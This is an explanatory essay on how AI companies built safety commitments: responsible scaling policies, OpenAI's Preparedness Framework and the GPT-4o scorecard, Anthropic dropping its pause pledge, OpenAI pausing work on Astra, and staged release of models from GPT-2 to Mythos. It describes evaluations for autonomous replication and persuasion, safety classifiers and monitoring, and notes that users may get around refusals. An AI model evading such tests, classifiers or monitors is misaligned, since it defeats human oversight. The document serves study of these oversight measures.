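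Close to 600 employees signed a letter against the deal. The number later grew to about 1,000, a quarter of the Maven total, although Google now had more than twice as many employees. A former employee who had resigned over Maven told Nolan that layoffs had weakened workers, and that Google had closed many of the internal mailing lists they once used to organise. Protest was also less effective because OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia had accepted similar terms, so Google could argue that it was doing nothing unusual. Anthropic had refused, and the Pentagon had labelled it a "supply chain risk" and told the military and its contractors to stop using its products. Anthropic challenged the label in court.

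The critics in 2026 included existential-safety researchers. Alex Turner, a DeepMind researcher known for work on why AI systems might seek power, wrote that he had spent two months trying to prevent the agreement and called it "shameful". Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who has long studied existential risk at Cambridge, judged its terms "strictly weaker" than OpenAI's. Neither community had stopped the deal by early May, nor had the employees who forced Google to retreat in 2018.

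### What outlived the pledge

Much of the review system outlasted the list of forbidden uses, although Google reorganised it. WIRED reported in January 2024 that the company had split up Gennai's responsible innovation team and that she no longer led it. A spokesperson said the team's work would continue. Google still publishes an annual report on responsible AI. Digital Watch's *Google outlines progress in responsible AI development* summarises one of these reports, which describes several layers of oversight, expert review and automated attempts to make models misbehave. The company also has a frontier safety framework for the most dangerous AI abilities.

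Google kept the committees, the tests and the weighing of benefits against risks, all of which leave the final decision to its managers, but it gave up the public prohibitions. Those had allowed employees and outsiders to point to a particular contract and say the company had broken its word. Reviewers can still ask for a safer version of Gemini before it goes on sale, but under the Pentagon agreement they cannot stop the military from using it in lawful ways that the 2018 principles would have ruled out.

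## What did existential-safety researchers add to internal review?

Google's reviewers judged each project when it reached them, so managers who badly wanted a launch could always conclude that its benefits outweighed its risks. Existential-safety researchers proposed that a developer name dangerous abilities in advance, test its models for them, and promise to add safeguards or halt work if a model had one. Anthropic (2026) calls these promises conditional, or "if-then", commitments. Similarly, doctors who run clinical trials have long agreed before the first patient enrols on what would end the trial early, because people who have spent years on a drug may not judge the results calmly.

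### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

OpenAI published an early version of the idea in its Charter in April 2018, two months before Google's AI Principles. OpenAI feared that the development of artificial general intelligence would become a race with no time for safety precautions. It therefore promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building such a system first. It suggested that a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of the project succeeding within two years.

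Nobody could have measured whether this condition held, because OpenAI would decide for itself whether a rival was safety-conscious and there was no accepted way to estimate the rival's chances. The promise also did not cover reckless rivals, which are more dangerous. OpenAI never announced that it had applied the clause, and Euronews (2026) reported in April that the company's new principles no longer contained it.

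OpenAI also wrote in the Charter that it expected safety and security concerns to reduce how much research it published, and to make it more important to share safety, policy and standards research. This was an unusual announcement, because openness was then the custom among AI researchers. But OpenAI did not say which findings would be too dangerous to publish, or who would decide.

The Charter does not name its authors. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, who had co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, both worked at OpenAI at the time, and existential-safety researchers had worried about a race for years. They probably influenced the document, but there is no public record of who drafted which clause.

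### From dangerous abilities to scaling policies

*Model Evaluation for Extreme Risks* (2023), by Toby Shevlane of Google DeepMind and colleagues at several companies, universities and non-profits, described the tests that a more precise promise would need. Some would show whether a model could do something extremely dangerous, such as carrying out cyberattacks, manipulating people, helping to acquire weapons or spreading on its own, and others whether it was inclined to. Shevlane and colleagues wanted the results to influence whether a company continued training a model, whether it released it, how tightly it secured it and what it told outsiders.

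Several people with backgrounds in existential safety co-wrote the paper. They included Christiano; Allan Dafoe, who had founded an AI governance research group at Bostrom's institute in Oxford; and Shahar Avin, who worked at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. But Iason Gabriel, a political philosopher who had helped write DeepMind's 2021 survey of ethical and social risks, was also a co-author.

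ARC Evals (now METR), the team that had tested GPT-4 for autonomous replication, proposed that AI companies make a set of promises called a responsible scaling policy. Beth Barnes, a former OpenAI researcher, led the team. "Scaling" means training models with more computing power, which is largely how AI companies improve them. The developer would state which abilities it could handle safely with its current protections, and at what point it would have to stop until the protections improved.

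Anthropic published the first such policy on 19 September 2023 and credited ARC Evals with originating the approach. That credit ties the idea to existential-safety researchers about as firmly as the footnote in the GPT-4 system card ties that document to ethics researchers. Anthropic modelled its "AI Safety Levels" loosely on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, the research group that Dafoe founded, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level.

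OpenAI followed in December 2023 with its Preparedness Framework, from a team led by Aleksander Madry, an MIT professor known for studying how small changes to an input can fool a model. Google DeepMind announced its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024, and Dafoe, who had joined the company by then, was one of the announcement's three signatories. Anthropic counts both frameworks as a success of its own policy and says they came "within a few months" of it. Google DeepMind's came eight months later, four days before companies made their promises to governments at the Seoul summit, so government pressure may explain its timing just as well as Anthropic's example does. The format of all three documents still came from the researchers who had proposed it in 2023.

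### How GPT-4o passed its review

OpenAI's scorecard for GPT-4o, which it published in August 2024, shows how a decision worked under the first version of its framework. The company graded each risk as low, medium, high or critical. It could release a model only if every grade was medium or below after safeguards, and could develop it further only if every grade was high or below. For the risk of persuasion, the steps were these:

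1. **Choose a risk.** The framework covered cyberattacks, persuasion, autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Persuasion was on the list because a model that could change people's minds very effectively might be used to manipulate them on a large scale.
2. **Test for the ability.** OpenAI measured how far articles and chatbots from GPT-4o shifted people's opinions on political topics, and compared the shift with the effect of articles by professional writers. The AI was no more persuasive overall, but it did better in three of twelve comparisons. The company also tested the model's voice on more than 3,800 people, and found that its audio clips had 78% of the effect of clips recorded by humans.
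3. **Compare the result with the threshold.** OpenAI had fixed its thresholds before the experiment. The voice counted as low risk, while the text just crossed into medium.
4. **Apply safeguards.** A high grade would have obliged the company to reduce the risk, for example by training the model to refuse certain requests.
5. **Retest.** OpenAI would then have graded the model again with the safeguards in place.
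6. **Decide.** The worst of the four grades determined the overall one. The other three were low, so GPT-4o as a whole was a medium risk and OpenAI could release it.

GPT-4o did not need steps 4 and 5, because it was already at medium. In most of the other tests it was nowhere near a dangerous level. It failed all 100 attempts to replicate autonomously from start to finish, and it solved only 19% of hacking exercises designed for high-school students, even with ten tries at each. The case therefore illustrates the procedure well but is weak evidence that OpenAI would have followed it if that had required a major sacrifice. METR and Apollo Research ran their tests after the text version of GPT-4o was already in use, so their results could not have influenced that release.

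OpenAI replaced the rule in April 2025, when it announced an update that reduced the four grades to two thresholds. A model reaches "High" if it could amplify existing ways of causing severe harm, and "Critical" if it could create unprecedented ones. Under the updated *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI can release a High model without lowering its grade to medium, as long as safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI has since rated several models High for cybersecurity, including GPT-5.6 Sol.

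The new rule is more realistic, because a model that refuses to help with a cyberattack still has the ability to help, and somebody may get around the refusal. It is also harder for outsiders to check, because "sufficiently" requires judgement. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical analysis from the time, pointed out that OpenAI had not yet specified what it would do about a model that reached Critical.

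The company also moved persuasion, the only risk on which GPT-4o had scored above low, out of the framework. OpenAI argued that persuasion did not meet its definition of severe harm, and now addresses it through rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. Mowshowitz found this argument unconvincing in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. He accepted that society as a whole has to deal with much of the problem, but thought OpenAI should still measure it.

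### Thresholds compared with principles

Google's committees and the newer frameworks are good at catching different things:

| Question | Review by principles (Google from 2018) | Review by thresholds (frameworks from 2023) |
|---|---|---|
| What can reviewers refuse? | A customer, a product or a particular use | The release or further training of a whole model |
| What evidence do they need? | A convincing argument that a project conflicts with a principle | Test results that show a model has, or may have, a named ability |
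| Who decides? | Committees of employees, with executives for the hardest cases | Executives, with advice from employees and sometimes approval by a board |
| What falls outside the review? | Dangers of a general model that no single project brings to light | Discrimination, poor working conditions, most surveillance and other harms short of a catastrophe |

Google's committee could turn down credit-scoring work before anyone had built the software. A capability threshold could not have stopped that project, because a system can treat loan applicants unfairly without being unusually capable. But a committee that reviews one product at a time may approve many harmless uses of a model without considering whether it could also help someone make a biological weapon.

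The main weakness of thresholds has been their dependence on tests. Anthropic found that its newer models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the models were safe. But passing these tests did not prove that a model would help an amateur in a real laboratory. The company supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous. More powerful models are also usually available by the time such trials finish.

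In May 2025 Anthropic activated the stricter safeguards of its third safety level, though it was unsure whether they were needed. The level required strong protection against people seeking help with chemical or biological weapons. To meet this requirement, its engineers developed classifiers, separate programs that check both a user's request and the model's answer and block dangerous content. Anthropic says the policy pushed it to build better classifiers. The company has an interest in saying so, but the classifiers exist, and this is some of the best evidence that a threshold changed what a company did.

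Insiders make the final decision in both kinds of review. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer" decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to protect the company's public mission, must also approve if the argument for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other developers pose anyway. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of employees recommends a rating to the company's leaders.

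### The harms without a threshold

Ethics researchers object that this approach, which *Whose Safety?* traces to the existential-safety community, lets companies present a narrow set of dangers as the whole of safety. The objection is strongest for harms that are small in each case but very common. Suppose recruitment software wrongly rejects 2% of qualified applicants overall but 5% of those with a disability. If a million qualified disabled people apply, the software wrongly rejects 30,000 more of them than it would at the overall rate. No frontier safety framework would require a developer to hold back this software, a model whose makers underpaid the people who labelled its data, or a model that helps employers monitor their staff.

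Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says the company also considers risks other than catastrophic ones important. Anthropic addresses those in its usage policy, which tells customers what they may not do, and in its research on AI's effects on society. It wants the scaling policy to cover the dangers it prioritises most, not all its obligations. OpenAI takes a similar approach to persuasion. This is a reasonable defence of a short document, and people who know how to test whether a model can help with biological weapons are seldom the right people to study hiring.

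The defence is weaker on consequences. OpenAI tested GPT-4o for several harms that ethics researchers care about, but these tests were not part of the scorecard, so no result on accents or privacy, however bad, would have triggered the rule against release. The tests were still serious, and OpenAI fixed some of the problems it found. It used 27 recorded English voices from many countries to check whether the model worked as well for people with different accents, and found no significant difference. It trained the model to refuse to identify people by their voices, because identifying them could help with surveillance, and the rate of correct refusals rose from 83% to 98%. It also tested whether the model would guess at a speaker's intelligence or religion.

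A developer could easily set such a rule. For instance, it could promise not to release a speech model that makes more than twice as many errors for one accent as for another. If-then commitments cover only catastrophes because that is what their designers feared, and ethics researchers could ask for thresholds of their own.

### Anthropic gives up its promise to pause

The original version of Anthropic's policy, as quoted by PC Gamer, "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company's safety procedures fall behind. Anthropic later loosened the details. In October 2024 it demoted autonomous replication, the ability ARC had looked for in GPT-4, from a threshold to a "checkpoint" that only prompted more tests. It also extended the time allowed between full evaluations from three months to six. In May 2025, the month it activated the third safety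 level, it stopped requiring that level's security to withstand sophisticated insiders.

Anthropic gave a reason for each change. It had concluded, for example, that the early levels of replication ability did not warrant stronger safeguards, and that testing every three months left no time to improve the tests. Some of the revisions were probably sensible, but Anthropic could revise a requirement in the month it took effect, so its requirements did not bind it very tightly.

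On 24 February 2026 Anthropic removed the unilateral commitment to pause. It said that its thresholds had proved too ambiguous to persuade other companies or governments that a danger had arrived, and that the political climate had turned against regulation. It also doubted that any company could meet the highest requirements alone. A report from RAND, an American research institute, had described the security needed to protect a model from the most capable states as "currently not possible".

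Anthropic's central argument was that if a careful developer pauses while others carry on, the least careful ones set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. If, for example, Anthropic added one percentage point to the risk of a catastrophe and its rivals together added six, a pause would reduce the total from seven points to six, unless Anthropic's absence made the rivals' systems more than one point riskier. The argument therefore depends on how much Anthropic influences other developers, which the policy does not estimate. The company conceded that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen".

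Semafor reported that a member of Anthropic's board had written approvingly of no longer "tying [ourselves] to the mast". Odysseus had his sailors tie him to the mast because he knew he would want to steer towards the Sirens once he heard them. An advance commitment is useful for the same reason, and is most useful when the company that made it would rather be free of it.

The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic promises to delay a model in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models. If it has or will soon have such a model and no competitor is close, it will wait until it has a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If all its competitors at that level can make such an argument, it will wait until its safeguards are at least as good as theirs. Anthropic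 does not promise to delay a model if a careless competitor is close behind, though it says it would "strongly consider" a pause in other circumstances.

A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automated research is likely to have doubled the pace of AI progress. If computing power and the efficiency of training methods each triple in a normal year, effective scale grows ninefold, and doubling the pace would make it grow 81-fold (nine times nine) in a year. In July 2026 Anthropic added that the threshold would not be met if AI was only keeping progress steady while other sources of progress slowed down. This makes the threshold harder to reach, at a time when AI already does a growing share of the research.

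In place of the old promise, Anthropic publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months and a "roadmap" of safety goals, which it calls non-binding and publicly grades itself against. Outsiders must review a risk report if it covers a highly capable model and omits important information. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has also been able to demand a review at other times. Readers will learn more about Anthropic's reasoning than before, but they can no longer hold the company to a rule about when it must stop.

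Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely thought it had broken its commitments. Some concluded that no AI company's promises about safety were worth much. The criticism reached a wider audience on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's initial public offering raised more than $81 billion. *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which concluded that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company", accused it of racing to build self-improving AI while warning against it, and of using its reputation for safety to attract investors.

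The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, organised the statement. Its newsletter, *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), reported more than 1,000 signatures within a week. The signatories came from both communities and included Rumman Chowdhury, who works on auditing AI for bias; Simone Browne, a scholar of surveillance; and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has warned about superintelligence for two decades. *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) noted that Guillaume Verdon, who campaigns for faster AI development, also signed. The signatories agree about Anthropic but would want very different things from it, and some run AI businesses of their own.

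One charge in the statement is that Anthropic had "quietly weakened its safety pledges". The company did weaken them, but it announced the February change in a long public post and lists its revisions at the end of the policy.

### OpenAI pauses a training run

The hardest known test of OpenAI's framework came on the night of 6 August 2026, when the company concluded that it could not rule out a Critical level of cybersecurity ability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) defines that level as the ability to find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended, real-world critical systems without human help, or to plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general instruction. OpenAI paused all internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules.

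Eleven days later, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had also stopped one form of training on its latest models for two weeks. Its largest planned training run was still on hold. The company had added monitoring that used about a fifth as much computing power as the work being monitored, and it described "great cost and delays" to its research.

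This is the clearest case so far of an AI company slowing down at least partly because of a threshold it had set in advance. OpenAI also cited a recent security incident at Hugging Face that involved its models but not Astra. It chose the length of the pause itself and wrote that it needed a broader approach than its current framework, which it planned to revise. By November it had released models under the Astra name, including GPT-6.2 Astra.

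Google DeepMind has kept and extended its framework. In September 2025 it sharpened the definitions of its "critical capability levels" and described in more detail how it decides whether a risk is acceptable (Google DeepMind, 2025). It also added a level for harmful manipulation, five months after OpenAI had dropped persuasion from its own framework. In April 2026 it introduced "tracked capability levels" in some areas.

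### Anthropic's two limits on military use

Two days after it gave up the promise to pause, Anthropic refused a demand from the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. The department wanted Anthropic to allow "any lawful use" of its Claude models. Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, named two uses the company would not support.

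One was mass surveillance within the United States. Amodei argued that the government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and that AI could assemble them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He did not object to lawful intelligence work abroad. The other was fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human. Amodei thought they might one day be critical for national defence, but he considered today's AI too unreliable to control them. He did not object to partly autonomous weapons like those used in Ukraine.

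These limits are much narrower than Google's 2018 list of excluded uses, but they are closer to that list than to a scaling policy because they prohibit a use regardless of how a model performs on tests of dangerous abilities. Ethics researchers and civil-liberties lawyers had made the argument about surveillance for years. Amodei came from existential safety, but he drew on other traditions to explain what his company would not sell.

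The department said that it did not intend to conduct mass surveillance or remove humans from targeting decisions. Fortune (2026) suggested that the two sides might disagree about what "autonomous" and "surveillance" meant in practice. Anthropic complained that legal language in the department's last offer would let the department ignore the safeguards at will. When the talks failed, President Trump ordered the federal government to stop working with Anthropic (Fortune, 2026), and the administration labelled the company a supply chain risk.

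Anthropic kept these limits under far more direct pressure than it had faced over its promise to pause. Keeping them also put less revenue at risk, because a company that loses the Pentagon as a customer can still sell to everyone else, but one that stops training new models may lose all its customers to rivals.

The courts have disagreed about the government's response. In August 2026 a federal judge in California called the designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). A month later an appeals court in Washington decided two to one for the government in a case about a different rule that the Pentagon had also relied on. The majority said the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it from doing national-security work (Huamani 2026, *Federal court says US government can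 label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October. On 20 November, Morse thought the full court would probably grant one, because it had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018 (Morse 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

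## Who introduced staged and restricted release?

Until about 2019, most machine-learning researchers expected one another to share their work freely. OpenAI challenged that custom when it held back GPT-2, a decision led by people with close ties to existential-safety research. But companies already had commercial reasons to restrict access to their models, and those reasons explain much of their current practice.

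### Openness and the early arguments against it

In 2001 about forty editors of the journal *Machine Learning* resigned over the cost of access and supported a free rival. In 2018 researchers organised a boycott of *Nature Machine Intelligence*, a new journal that would charge its readers. In *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019) cite the boycott, and conferences' growing demands for code and data, as signs of a strong norm of openness. Openness helps researchers build on one another's work and spreads the benefits beyond a few rich companies. But few labs always published a complete working system, and their reasons for holding back were often practical or commercial.

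Bostrom questioned the norm of openness in a 2017 paper on its strategic effects. He thought openness was mostly beneficial in the short term but could later keep rival developers so close together that none could slow down for safety without falling behind.

In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) made a more practical case for withholding some research. Their report grew out of a February 2017 workshop at Oxford and dealt with criminals, terrorists and oppressive governments. It covered only technology that already existed or might plausibly exist within five years. It excluded accidents, as well as algorithmic bias, which Brundage and colleagues thought had already received more attention than deliberate misuse.

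Eleven of the 26 authors worked at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford or at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and three worked at OpenAI. The others included the AI ethics researcher Joanna Bryson, two employees of a computer security company, and Peter Eckersley of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns for digital rights. So existential-safety researchers led the project, but they had a good deal of outside help, and the subject was not specifically theirs.

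Brundage and colleagues asked whether researchers should assess the risks of some work before publishing it, and whether they should share the most sensitive results only with organisations they trusted. Their example of sensitive work was AI that helps find flaws in software. They also suggested that a central provider could let people use a model without giving them its technical details.

The report openly took these ideas from elsewhere. Security specialists often keep a software flaw secret until its maker has had time to fix it, and biologists had long argued over experiments that make viruses more dangerous. Companies were already selling access to image recognition and similar services that they ran centrally. The report expressed doubt that secrecy alone could stop determined attackers, who might steal the code, and warned companies not to use fear of misuse as an excuse for protecting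 their competitive position. OpenAI backed selective sharing and pre-publication risk assessment in its post about the report.

### How OpenAI released GPT-2

OpenAI trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. On familiar topics, it could write a reasonable passage about half the time. On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced in *Better language models and their implications* that it would release only a much smaller version. It withheld the full model, the dataset and the training code because it feared people would use GPT-2 to produce "deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale".

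Three of the seven people credited with the announcement, Dario Amodei, Jack Clark and Miles Brundage, had co-written the malicious-use report a year earlier. OpenAI also quoted the prediction in its Charter that it would publish less. It called the decision an experiment, said it was unsure the decision was right, and promised to discuss it again in six months.

In May, OpenAI adopted a staged release so it could study the effects of each version before publishing a larger one. The sizes below are in parameters, the numbers a model adjusts as it learns. OpenAI initially gave slightly lower figures for the smaller versions.

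| Release in 2019 | Parameters | Share of full size | OpenAI's reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 8% | Researchers could experiment without having the full model |
| May | 355 million | 23% | Many others could already train something similar |
| August | 774 million | 50% | It had found useful applications and no attempts at malicious use |
| November | 1,558 million | 100% | Readers found the text only slightly more convincing than the August version's |

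OpenAI gave four research groups early access to the larger versions. Cornell University studied whether people believed the model's text, and the Middlebury Institute studied how extremists might use it. The University of Oregon worked on tests for bias, and the University of Texas at Austin worked on ways to detect machine-written text. OpenAI also published the legal agreement it used, so that other developers could copy the arrangement.

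In one group of readers at Cornell, 72% judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real articles from the *New York Times*. A person had picked out the better GPT-2 samples, as a propagandist probably would. In a later survey, readers scored the 355-million-parameter version 6.07 out of 10 for credibility, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. Most of the increase came with the 774-million version, which OpenAI had released in August. In the post announcing that release, OpenAI also wrote that research on synthetic text had made it more cautious about releasing language models.

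Researchers at Middlebury showed that extremists could train GPT-2 further to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadism. OpenAI built a detector that recognised about 95% of the full model's text, but thought a usable one might need to be at least 99.9% accurate. If 10,000 of a million articles were machine-written, a detector that was right about 95% of both the machine-written and the human-written articles would catch 9,500 machine-written ones but also wrongly flag 49,500 human-written ones. At 99.9% accuracy, it would wrongly flag only 990.

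By November, OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse", but it admitted that it could not know about every threat. Spammers, for example, have no reason to tell a developer which model they use. Staged release is also inherently limited, because testing a small model cannot fully reveal what a larger one will do, and a developer cannot take back files that people have already downloaded.

### Whose experiment was it?

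Irene Solaiman and 14 co-authors wrote OpenAI's main account of the experiment, a report published in August 2019 and updated in November. They recommended better ways to weigh the benefits of a release against its risks, a system for outsiders to take part in that analysis, and regular communication between developers about unreleased models.

The authors do not fit neatly into either community. Solaiman worked on bias and social impact at OpenAI and later joined Hugging Face. Brundage had come from the Future of Humanity Institute, and Clark had been a technology journalist. Amanda Askell was a philosopher, Ariel Herbert-Voss worked on computer security, and Sarah Kreps was a political scientist at Cornell. Three others studied terrorism at Middlebury.

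As well as studying misuse, OpenAI tested GPT-2 for biases about gender, race and religion, and used the results in the model card it published with the full version. It concluded that researchers still needed common standards for studying bias. Existential-safety researchers therefore deserve more of the credit for the original decision to withhold GPT-2, but both groups contributed to the study of its effects.

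### Was it worth withholding?

Many academics disliked the decision. In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, Howard (2019) reported two of their complaints, that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI was withholding it only to attract media attention. The company did give some journalists a demonstration while most researchers had only the small version. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, praised the gradual release but questioned the fanfare.

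The stronger objection was that others could replicate the model. By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had reproduced GPT-2, and the chipmaker Nvidia had trained a similar model with more than five times as many parameters. Vanya Cohen, a recent Brown University graduate who had made his own open version, also thought secrecy hindered defence. He argued in MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) that large models were the best available tools for detecting the text they produce. OpenAI partly answered this by publishing about 250,000 text samples from each version, but outsiders could not use those samples to test the full model on their own questions.

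OpenAI had already acknowledged in February that some researchers could reproduce the model. It hoped to limit their number at first and give the field time for a discussion. Clark also wanted practice for when someone built artificial general intelligence, because developers would then need "a huge amount of historical examples". Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, thought staged release did little good for a model so easy to copy, but agreed that it might set a useful precedent.

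Other developers followed the precedent. Hugging Face and the Allen Institute explicitly adopted similar staged releases, and AI21 Labs published only a version of its text generator that was the same size as models already public. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich who had announced his own copy of GPT-2, decided not to publish it after discussions with OpenAI and others. He concluded that a habit of caution was worth supporting even if this model was fairly harmless. A year later he co-founded EleutherAI, a group that built openly available alternatives to GPT-3.

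The experiment therefore did more to set a precedent than to provide protection. In *Import AI 375*, Clark (2024), by then at Anthropic, criticized the "very confident claims" that he and his colleagues had made about AI safety and policy. He compared forecasting risks to trading shares, where someone can be right about what will happen but wrong about when. Willison (2024) noted in *GPT-2 five years later* that anyone could by then train a GPT-2-class model for about $20.

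The early warning also had a drawback, because companies can cite it to argue against later ones. In *How we think about safety and alignment*, OpenAI described its treatment of GPT-2 as "outsized caution" from a time when it expected artificial general intelligence to arrive in a sudden leap. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*, reported Brundage's reply that nothing about the release had depended on expecting a leap. Brundage saw the release as an early case of the gradual deployment that OpenAI now favoured, and feared that the company was demanding overwhelming proof of danger before it would be careful.

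Brundage has the better case on this point, since the harms named in 2019 were spam, fake news and abuse, and OpenAI shared what it learned at each step. But Clark's remarks from that year show that some of the people involved were also practicing for a much more powerful system, so existential safety was a real motive, even though OpenAI's public argument hardly relied on it.

### From downloads to controlled access

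In June 2020 OpenAI offered its next model, GPT-3, through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send text to the developer's computers and receive an answer. Because the customer never has the model itself, the company can charge for each use, watch for abuse, change the model, or cut off a customer's access. OpenAI could do none of these things with GPT-2 once it had released the files.

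OpenAI gave commercial and safety reasons for the API: sales would pay for research, few customers had computers that could run such a large model, and the company could respond more easily to misuse. Safety was probably not the decisive reason, because cloud companies had sold other kinds of AI in the same way for years. Brundage and colleagues had noticed in 2018 that the arrangement could also limit misuse, and so contributed a public-interest argument for an existing business model.

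Later staged releases added users at each step instead of releasing larger models. In 2022 OpenAI opened its image generator DALL·E 2 to a small group, then to people on a waiting list, and finally to anyone. Google gave its chatbot Bard to "trusted testers" in February 2023 before opening it to the public. Software companies had long used private trials to find faults and build demand, so a waiting list is weak evidence of concern about safety.

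Limiting who may download a model has proved difficult. Meta offered the first LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, and within about a week someone had leaked it online. Developers who want to control access to a powerful model therefore usually keep it on their own servers.

Anthropic's limited release of Mythos is closer to what Brundage and colleagues had in mind in 2018. They suggested almost exactly this arrangement, in which trusted organisations might share vulnerability-finding AI that would be harmful if widely available. In April 2026 Anthropic sent a preview of Mythos to about 150 organisations, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly* (2026). It limited access because the model was so good at finding security flaws, as South China Morning Post's *Anthropic opens powerful Mythos AI model to public* (2026) explains. In June it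 released Fable 5, with added safeguards, to everyone, but kept Mythos restricted. Two of the 2018 authors, Amodei and Clark, had since co-founded Anthropic.

Within weeks, the US government was also involved in the release decision. Anthropic withdrew its Mythos-class models worldwide after a US export control order, iTnews reported in *Anthropic pulls Mythos-class models globally*. On 26 June, the government released Mythos to some American companies, according to *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (Albergotti and Smith, 2026). OpenAI gave one of its new models a limited release the same day.

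### What ethics researchers built

Ethics researchers were also changing how people released AI, mainly by attaching conditions and documents to work that others could still obtain. In March 2018, Brent Hecht, who studies how people use computers, proposed with several colleagues that reviewers of computing papers expect authors to discuss the harm their work might do. In 2020, NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, required each paper to include a statement of its broader impact.

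The statements made researchers consider consequences before publication, but authors could write just a few vague lines. The following year, the conference replaced the separate statement with a checklist. Credit for this practice is also shared between the two groups. Allan Dafoe and Toby Shevlane, both known for work on extreme risks, helped write a guide to the statements.

Hecht also co-founded Responsible AI Licenses, whose licences let people use and modify a model or its code but forbid particular uses. Conventional open-source licences must allow use for any purpose. Anyone who passes on a model under a Responsible AI License must also pass on its restrictions.

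The best-known early example was BLOOM, a language model that more than 1,000 researchers built in a project called BigScience. Hugging Face coordinated the work and the French government provided a supercomputer. BigScience trained the model on 46 human languages and released it in July 2022. BLOOM had 176 billion parameters, about as many as GPT-3. BigScience also published a model card, an account of where the data came from and an estimate of the carbon emissions. The licence prohibited using BLOOM to predict whether someone would commit a crime or to give medical advice. It also prohibited publishing BLOOM's text without saying that a machine wrote it.

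BigScience also gated parts of its training data, requiring people to accept its ethical charter before downloading them. Gating was older than AI ethics, as hospitals and universities had long required researchers to complete ethics training and sign an agreement before using patients' records. Hugging Face made gating easy by letting anyone who uploads a dataset or model require users to apply for access.

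Licences like BLOOM's soon spread to commercial models. The makers of the image generator Stable Diffusion adapted it in August 2022, and Meta put a list of forbidden uses in the licence for Llama 2 a year later. Enforcement is weak because developers seldom know what people do with a downloaded model. A licence is also unlikely to deter criminals. It has more effect on established companies, which have lawyers and something to lose.

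By then Solaiman was at Hugging Face, and in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) she arranged the choices on a scale with six levels:

| Level | What outsiders can get | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Only what the developer publishes about the model | DeepMind's Gopher |
| Gradual or staged | More of the model, or wider access, over time | GPT-2 |
| Hosted | Use through the developer's own website or app | Midjourney, an image generator |
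| Cloud or API | A connection for their own software, which also allows large-scale tests | GPT-3 |
| Downloadable | The model's files, but not everything that went into making it | Meta's OPT |
| Fully open | The model, with its code and data | BLOOM |

The scale shows that the choice between "open" and "closed" is crude. BLOOM sits at the open end, although its licence forbids some uses and parts of its data were gated. Solaiman's career connects the two traditions, since she led OpenAI's report on GPT-2 before joining the company behind BLOOM. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), which examines the risks and benefits of doing so, cites both her scale and the Responsible AI Licenses.

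### Misuse or concentrated power?

People favour different tools because they disagree about which danger is worse. Fraudsters and terrorists can get any model that is open for download. But when only a few companies have a model, they decide who benefits, and the public has to trust what they say about it. Whittlestone and Ovadya listed this concentration of power as a risk of restriction. They thought people also disagreed about whether restrictions work and how soon much more dangerous systems would arrive. Someone who expects such systems within a few years has more reason to practise withholding models now.

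Restriction works best if it gives defenders time to act. A software company can fix a flaw before its discoverer publishes the details, but there is no similar fix for the public's tendency to believe a well-written lie. Shevlane and Dafoe therefore argued in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) that AI researchers should not assume publication helps defenders as often as it does in computer security.

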